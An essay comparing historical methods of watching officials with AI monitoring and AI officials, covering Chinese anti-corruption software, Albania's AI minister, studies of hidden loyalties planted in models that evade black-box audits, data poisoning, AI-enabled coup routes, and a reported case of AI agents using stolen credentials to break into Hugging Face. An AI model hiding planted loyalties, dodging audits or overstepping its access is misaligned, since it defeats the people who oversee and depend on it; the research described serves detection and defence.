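Such a test can still deter treason despite its false alarms, because a disloyal official faces a 95 percent chance of exposure and a loyal one only a 5 percent chance of a false accusation. In the earlier model of the vizier, these figures would raise the price of an able man's treason from 1.1 to about 21, even if the ruler punished everyone the test flagged. He would lose 495 loyal officials along with 95 disloyal ones, but those who remained would have strong reasons not to plot.

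This works only if the ruler runs the test rarely. If he ran it every month and the errors were independent, it would flag 46 percent of his loyal officials at least once within a year, and loyalty would protect them very little. The 95 percent figure is also an assumption. Nobody has measured how well any system detects disloyalty, and people who know about a system will try to avoid it.

China's closest approach to automated monitoring of political reliability assesses institutions. *科技赋能政治监督* (Xue 2026), an article in the central commission's newspaper, describes a system in Chongqing that rates the "political ecology" of 255 party committees. The system combines findings from 27 offices, including the auditors and the personnel department, into an index with headings such as political leadership and the use of power. It has issued 323 warnings. In the one case the article describes, a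 state company had weak party organisation and a risk of losing public assets, and its managers drew up 106 corrective measures. The inputs are mostly the judgements of human inspectors, so if they are lenient towards a well-connected committee, its score will probably be too high.

### What the old monitors could not do

AI clearly reduces the work of checking records. Wang Conghu says that paper bids for a big project sometimes filled a truck, and that staff could spend days just finding the files for one tender. In Hefei in 2025, an AI system helped reviewers evaluate bids for lifts in fifteen minutes instead of the usual three and a half hours. Faster checking also means that more records can be checked. In Wuhan, one building firm with a handful of employees and no construction crew had won 116 repair contracts over five years, and a person checking any single contract might have noticed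 nothing. Computers also don't tire of such work, as Soviet commissars and Qing censors surely did.

AI systems can also review past decisions. Anhui province has ordered that people and AI together recheck every construction project since 2021. Such reviews partly make up for a weakness of rotation, because officials' old decisions can still be examined after they are transferred.

Local ties are a harder problem. A program has no relatives in the county and can't be won over with hospitality, but local clerks compile the land register it reads, and some officials will falsify their data, as Chen's sources acknowledged. Comparing several sources exposes some of these lies, but it would not expose one that every local office had agreed on.

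Officials also adapt. According to Wang Conghu, firms now seldom hand over cash at the time of a contract, and instead pay three or five years later or give shares to an official's relatives. The head of a state investment company in Liuzhou had a businessman keep his bribes for him until he retired. A county deputy party secretary had his nephew pretend to invest 760,000 yuan in a project and collect 2 million in "profits". Inspectors caught both men, but methods that go undetected are unlikely to appear in any article.

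London's police union, which had not known about the software, advised officers to stop taking work phones home (Police Professional, *Metropolitan Police Federation warns officers not to take work phones home*, 2026). The union called the system "automated suspicion" and said it could mistake illness or a heavy workload for wrongdoing. An officer who fears that mistake may come to work sick, or refuse overtime when the force needs him.

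Wang Conghu observes that Chinese officials who put work out to tender have become so wary that some hesitate to hold even ordinary meetings with companies. Avoiding these meetings prevents some corruption, but it also keeps officials from learning what a project such as a road should cost. The same caution made land bureaus offer fewer plots after inspections, but inspection teams leave after a month or two, while the monitoring software stays in place.

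### Whoever runs the system

Someone has to choose which records the system checks and how high to set each threshold, and the same person may be able to remove a name from the list of alerts before anyone else sees it. David Cowhig, who translated Lü's essay, writes in his introduction that the results depend on who controls the data and the criteria. A bribed administrator could hide an official from every inspector in the province, while a bribed censor could hide only what he knew. The administrator could also lower the threshold for a rival's department, so that honest inspectors would investigate more of its officials. Neither the Chinese nor the British reports describe such a case, but it would be difficult to detect from outside.

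Gong recommends auditing the algorithms to prevent bias and abuse of power. In the same essay, Gong says that the party's political requirements should be built into the rules for screening data and issuing warnings, so the auditors would be judging the system by the wishes of the people who run it. Several thousand of the commissions' own staff already come under investigation each year, and a corrupt inspector would gain far more from controlling the software than from controlling one case.

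London has more outside checks. *Met Palantir pilot* (Adshead, 2026) examined the Metropolitan Police's assessment of the privacy risks and found gaps in governance, transparency and consultation with staff. When the force wanted to give Palantir a £50 million contract, the mayor's policing office blocked it. Palantir took legal action, arguing that the office had wrongly considered the company's "values and ethics" (Reuters, *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived 'values'*, 2026). It later settled the claim, and by December it was back at the force for another pilot (Jaffer, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*, 2026). The mayor could publicly delay the police chief's choice of monitor and give reasons for doing so, whereas no Chinese county has an elected body that could do this to the discipline commission.

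Central control of the records creates a second target. The Post's sources said a single collection of the spy agencies' messages would be a treasure trove for foreign intelligence services. The Qing emperors' secret letters were safer in this respect, because a spy would have had to steal them one at a time.

### Could a ruler now employ people he distrusts?

There is a good argument that AI monitoring could let a ruler appoint abler but less devoted officials. Commissars were expensive and often ignorant, and they slowed down the commanders they watched. Software can watch every official for little more than the cost of watching one, without countersigning anything or sitting in on meetings, and officials cannot befriend it. It can also apply specialist knowledge, as Zhejiang's rules do, so the ruler no longer has to choose between a loyal monitor who doesn't understand the work and an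 expert who might change sides. If software raises the chance of catching a traitor even moderately, the ruler can appoint abler people to thousands of posts that he now fills with mediocre officials because they are safe.

There is fairly good evidence for using AI to monitor officials in posts where the main danger is theft. A provincial governor could let a clever outsider with no political friends run procurement, because AI would check every bid and score against the others. The case is weaker where the danger is betrayal. The Chinese and London systems have caught people who took bribes, claimed benefits twice or lied about their hours, but no published account suggests that they have uncovered a plot. A general who plans to change sides needs only a few conversations with people he trusts, and he can have them outdoors to avoid being recorded.

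How rulers use the information also matters. Gansu province's party personnel department has turned the résumés of all officials at or above the rank of deputy division head into searchable data for use in appointments, according to 中国新闻周刊's *1200卷干部档案，有200多条问题* (2026). Such a system could help a province find able people it would otherwise overlook. It could equally help the province exclude anyone with a blemish on their file, which would favour officials who had never attempted anything difficult. In the American case, the screening was allegedly meant to find opponents.

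A ruler who did want to keep them would have to act as though he believed the system when it cleared someone, and rulers frightened enough to read everyone's messages may find that difficult. He would also face the old tradeoff in choosing an administrator, since anyone skilled enough to notice tampering with the software could also do the tampering.

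## Whether AI officials would still need commissars, rotation and inspectors

A ruler who distrusts his officials could use AI to replace them instead of to watch them. An AI official is an AI system that does work or makes decisions a human official would otherwise handle. It has no home county, no brothers who own land and no retirement to save for. But a company trained it and a government office runs it, and either may have given it instructions the ruler doesn't know about. Much of the old distrust would therefore shift from the official to the people who train and run it.

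Suppose a province uses an AI system to award its road contracts. The company that trained the system is its developer, and the office that deploys it and writes its standing instructions is its operator. A contractor may have adapted the model in between, and local clerks enter the bids. If the finance ministry tells the system to prefer the cheapest bid and the governor's office tells it to prefer local firms, somebody must have settled in advance whose instructions prevail. Each of the older devices has a possible counterpart for such a system:

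| Device | Problem with human officials | Does it persist with an AI official? | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared command | A commander may give a treasonous order | Yes, if someone has planted a hidden loyalty or taken over the operator's account | A second system, from another developer, that must approve important orders |
| Rotation | A long-serving official builds a local following | Hardly for the system, but its supplier may become very hard to replace | Changes of model or supplier at set intervals |
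| Rule of avoidance | An official favours relatives and neighbours | Yes, because developers and operators have interests of their own | A ban on using a system to judge matters in which its developer or operator has a stake |
| Inspection | An official steals, takes bribes or idles | Partly: the system has no use for a bribe, but the people who instruct it and supply its data do | Outside audits of the model, its training data, its instructions and its logs |

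Shared command would take much less time with AI officials. A Soviet commissar had to read the dispatches and sit with the commander, but a second AI system could review an order in seconds. If the two systems disagreed, a person would still have to decide between them, as Trotsky's military councils did.

Rotation would also lose its main drawback, because a new model could start with its predecessor's complete files and would not need three years to learn about a county. But a company that had run a province's tax collection for ten years might be as hard to remove as an entrenched governor. The ministry would have to change companies, because switching to the same company's next model would not help. The staff who kept the files and instructions would stay, as the clerks did when a Qing magistrate left.

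Inspectors could test an AI official in a way that no censor could test a human one, by giving it an old set of bids again with the companies' names swapped and checking whether the award changed. This should expose favouritism in routine decisions, but it would probably miss a bias that appears only in rare circumstances, unless the inspectors happened to recreate them.

### The case for dismissing the monitors

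The principal-agent problem disappears if the official wants only what the ruler wants, or if the ruler can see everything the official does. In the first case the ruler would not need to monitor the official, and in the second he could pay even a selfish official strictly by his actions. An AI official might meet both conditions, since engineers can train it to obey and log all of its work.

An AI official that could not be bribed would also remove the link between ability and treason. In Egorov and Sonin's model, an enemy can buy an able vizier cheaply because the vizier is confident about which side will win. An AI official might judge the likely winner just as well and still have no use for the enemy's money. The ruler could then appoint the most capable system available without worrying that its ability made it dangerous. This would end the tradeoff between loyalty and competence, which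 monitors only reduced.

A ruler with AI officials would need no commissars, so he would not have to worry about commissars and generals becoming friends. He could test the system on thousands of invented cases before appointing it, including some with bribes on offer, and then use the same system in every county. It would not become timid for fear of arrest, as Soviet soldiers apparently did, and it would not need a share of the spoils, a promotion or a safe retirement.

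If such a system existed and the ruler knew he had it, paying people to watch it would waste money. Most replies to this argument concern how he would know that he had such a system.

Training an AI system to complete its tasks does not remove the need for supervision. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. This was closer to excessive zeal than to treason, but a loyal official who broke into another ministry to finish a report on time would need supervision too.

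### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system the title of an official. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an avatar called Diella as minister for artificial intelligence. He promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible" (Shehu 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services.

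Diella's title of minister came with little power. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes a decree of 19 September 2025 under which Rama himself "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. Two weeks after Rama presented Diella as a minister, AlgorithmWatch judged that it was not really part of the government. The article includes Rama in a series of people who have promised AI politicians, starting with a YouTuber who petitioned in 2017 to put a Russian voice assistant on the presidential ballot.

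In February 2026 Diella, Albania's AI minister, was still a chatbot, and an IT expert told Shehu that there was no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that by August the government had promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of next year, according to the government announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the Media and Information Agency.

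In September 2026 Rama told the United Nations that his government had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). In November he still described procurement run entirely by AI as an aim, according to 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje*. Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join Diella. None of these reports describes either assistant deciding a tender. Less conspicuous systems, such as the one that helps reviewers evaluate bids in Hefei, have done more of an official's work.

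Prosecutors accuse senior officials of the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. According to IntelliNews, which summarises an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP, prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone by August. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

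If AKSHI ran Diella when the avatar began evaluating tenders, the system would be judging contracts in which its own operator had an interest. This would resemble posting a Qing magistrate to his home county, which the avoidance rule forbade. Diella's speech to parliament, as DW reported, included the line "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function." Under the avoidance rule, the Qing court judged officials by their origin because it could not observe their work well enough.

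AKSHI built the Diella chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), and a private company helped produce the avatar. A New York Times report reprinted by Alfapress raised the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. Dr. Hoxhaj, an expert quoted in the report, said "only time will tell", but pointed out that the government had not interfered in the investigation of AKSHI.

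A minister that cannot be punished may also be useful to the people behind it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes an observer's joke: "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot." Rama's decree should make this harder, because it names a human who is responsible. Diella seems to have decided nothing so far, so we can learn little from the affair about how well an AI official would do the job, though we do get an idea of who might be running one.

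### Searching for a hidden loyalty

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it has been trained to serve the interests of one person or group without its users knowing. To test whether auditors can find hidden objectives, Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained one into a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model learned to give whatever answers it believed an automated grader would like, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three discovered it using the training data, the model's behaviour and tools for reading its internal activity. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed to discover the objective.

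Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained something closer to political loyalty into three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open Chinese model, using about 60,000 invented conversations for each. In some conversations, the user held extreme views and would benefit a particular politician by acting on them, and the model encouraged the user to commit violence or sabotage. In the rest, the user lacked those views or a different politician stood to gain, and the model refused to help.

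After training, the models encouraged the user in about 70 percent of new conversations that met the conditions, but in at most 2.5 percent of those where the user's views did not fit and at most 1 percent of those about another politician. Their ordinary answers hardly changed. Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on data in which only 12.5, 6.25 or 3.1 percent of the material promoted the loyalty, and these models still encouraged the user 55 to 65 percent of the time.

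The two researchers then played the part of auditors who could exchange text with a model but not look inside it. They used five techniques, such as asking about its loyalties directly or writing the first words of its answer for it. With 30 answers per technique, each model gave 150 answers at each level of the auditor's knowledge. The table converts their percentages into numbers of answers that exposed the loyalty:

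| What the auditor knew | Three main models (answers out of 150 each) | Three diluted models (answers out of 150 each) |
|---|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The circumstances that trigger this one | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The politician it serves | 7, 5, 9 | 1, 1, 0 |

Detecting the loyalty depended on knowing the politician's name. The rates in the last row look low, but an auditor can keep asking, and even five revealing answers out of 150 might be enough to start an investigation. A ruler could have his auditors try the names of all his known rivals, but he would be less likely to think of an engineer at the company that trained the model. His auditors might also fail to recognise a revealing answer, because they wouldn't know what had been planted. Lamerton and Roger did know, and they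 checked each answer by hand.

When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the triggering circumstances, it brought out the planted behaviour in 8 to 10 of 20 conversations with each main model. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 14 of 20 conversations before any disloyal training, so an auditor who relied on this test alone could have judged a loyal model disloyal.

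Reading the training data worked much better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of 100 training conversations by how worrying they were. The rater picked out planted conversations even from the diluted data, though less precisely as their share fell. At the lowest share, a sample of 100 would have contained only about three.

This resembles the difference between asking a colonel whether he is loyal and reading his letters, except that the developer controls the data the auditor reads. A company that had deliberately planted a loyalty could give the auditor a copy of the data with the evidence removed, just as Chinese local governments could withhold or falsify the records that Zero Trust needed. An audit of the data is more likely to catch an outsider or a rogue employee who secretly tampered with it, because the company would then have good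 reason to help.

These experiments differ quite a lot from the case of an AI official. The Qwen models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and urging a stranger to commit sabotage is much cruder than steering contracts to one firm for years. A subtler loyalty would probably be harder to find. But a government that bought an AI official could insist on more access than these auditors had. Lamerton and Roger cite one study in which simple tests of a model's internal activity detected planted behaviour, though nobody knows whether such tests would work on a model trained to evade them. They also cite a finding that further safety training can leave planted behaviour in place and that some kinds of training teach a model to hide it.

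### One model in a thousand posts

If each of a thousand human governors independently has a 1 percent chance of being a traitor, about ten will be traitors, and the other 990 can help put them down. If copies of one model hold all thousand posts instead, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone has planted a hidden loyalty in that model, the expected number of traitors is still ten. But there is a 99 percent chance that there are none, and a 1 percent chance that all thousand are traitors serving the same master.

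Most rulers would prefer the human governors in this example, even though some of them would almost certainly be traitors. Honest mistakes follow the same pattern. A magistrate who misread a new tax rule harmed one county, but a model that misreads it does so everywhere on the same day. The model's error is easier to notice and correct, which partly makes up for its size.

The counterpart to dual command, requiring a second model to approve every important order, would help here. If each model had an independent 1 percent chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance that both were compromised would be one in 10,000. A second copy of the first model would add almost no protection, because any loyalty planted in the original would also be in the copy.

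Even two models from different companies may be less independent than they appear, because developers train on many of the same web pages. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple hidden trigger in models of modest size, up to 13 billion parameters. Someone who published such documents online might affect several companies' models at once. Lamerton and Roger also cite a finding that traits can pass from one model to another through training data that looks harmless, so a company that trains its model on a competitor's output may copy a loyalty without knowing it. A ruler who wants two independent monitors would have to ask where each model's training data came from, much as the Qing asked about an official's teachers and relatives.

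### Auditors and the people who pay them

An auditor who depends on the company he audits is poorly placed to report bad news. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced dates for carrying out an AI accord that six companies had signed in September. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to set up their own safety team and hire an outside auditor to monitor their models by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027.

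Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which gives them an advantage similar to the one Chinese county party secretaries had over their inspectors until 2016. Companies choose their financial auditors too, and that system is still useful, but it is backed by law.

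If the government did the testing, the auditor would no longer depend on the company but might depend on the White House instead. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the government's own centre for AI safety had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department, and the arrangement raised concerns about its independence. These concerns would matter most if the danger were an AI system loyal to the president himself, because the auditors would be reporting to his own office.

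An outside evaluator also needs insiders willing to talk. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News reported both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out, but did not specify what the three had done. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes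 OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI did let METR investigate an embarrassing failure, which is more than many organisations would do, and any company has secrets its staff may not pass on. But even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The Bolsheviks expected commanders to resent being watched, so Trotsky's decree of 1918 made interfering with a commissar a very serious crime. The employees who informed METR, unlike METR's own staff, had jobs at OpenAI to lose.

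### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most developed argument about hidden loyalties and political power. It starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized or held a state alone. A coup needs soldiers to act and officials to keep working, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group may be able to seize or hold power without anyone else's consent.

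They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI developer, perhaps its chief executive, could plant a secret loyalty in systems that the army and government later adopt. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into rivals' computers or design weapons. A secret loyalty could spread, because developers increasingly use AI to build their next models, and a disloyal system might pass its loyalty on to them.

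Davidson has put the chance of such coups at about 10 percent over the next thirty years, according to the summary of an interview in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This is a considered guess, since there are no past cases to calculate it from. The argument also depends on armies and ministries handing over a great deal of real authority to AI, and Albania has not handed over even its tenders.

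The first route changes what the tradeoff usually means. Earlier rulers watched their officials to prevent betrayal. A president planning to stay in office illegally would see officials as an obstacle, and fully obedient AI would remove that obstacle. To guard against this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions. Sharing access resembles dual command in protecting the ruler from his generals, but it also protects the constitution from the ruler.

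### Officials who could refuse

An official with enough independence to betray a ruler can also refuse an unlawful order. President Moi of Kenya kept officers from the opposition's ethnic groups away from swing areas because he could not count on them to pressure voters. He would not have needed to do this with obedient AI officers, and voters would have lost whatever protection the reluctant human officers gave them.

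Other people would lose protection as well. Gehlbach and his co-authors argue that a dictator keeps his promises to his agents partly because they could attempt a coup. Once he can do without his ministers, he has less reason to pay them or spare their lives. Lower down, a clerk who sees an illegal order can leak it or deliberately misplace it. An obedient AI system would carry it out, and only people with access to the logs might know.

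Human officials have often failed to refuse, however. Soviet secret police chiefs competed to exceed their arrest quotas in 1937. An AI system that would not order an arrest without evidence would have protected far more people than those men did. Developers can in principle train AI officials to refuse unlawful orders, and such officials would not have the fear for their families that kept many human officials quiet.

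Such a system would need a way to decide what the law requires when the authorities disagree. Suppose a president dissolves parliament and the highest court declares the dissolution void. Human officers would probably hesitate and divide, which would give both sides time to negotiate. Copies of a single model would all reach the same conclusion at once, so the outcome would depend on whether that conclusion was right.

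A ruler who wants to stop human officials from refusing unlawful orders has to frighten or replace thousands of people, and some of them will talk. With an AI official, he may only have to change one set of instructions or order a new version from the developer. An auditor would therefore have to test whether the system still refuses unlawful orders, as well as whether it obeys lawful ones. A ruler has little reason to commission the test for refusal, so a court or parliament would have to do it, with access to the same version that his ministries use.
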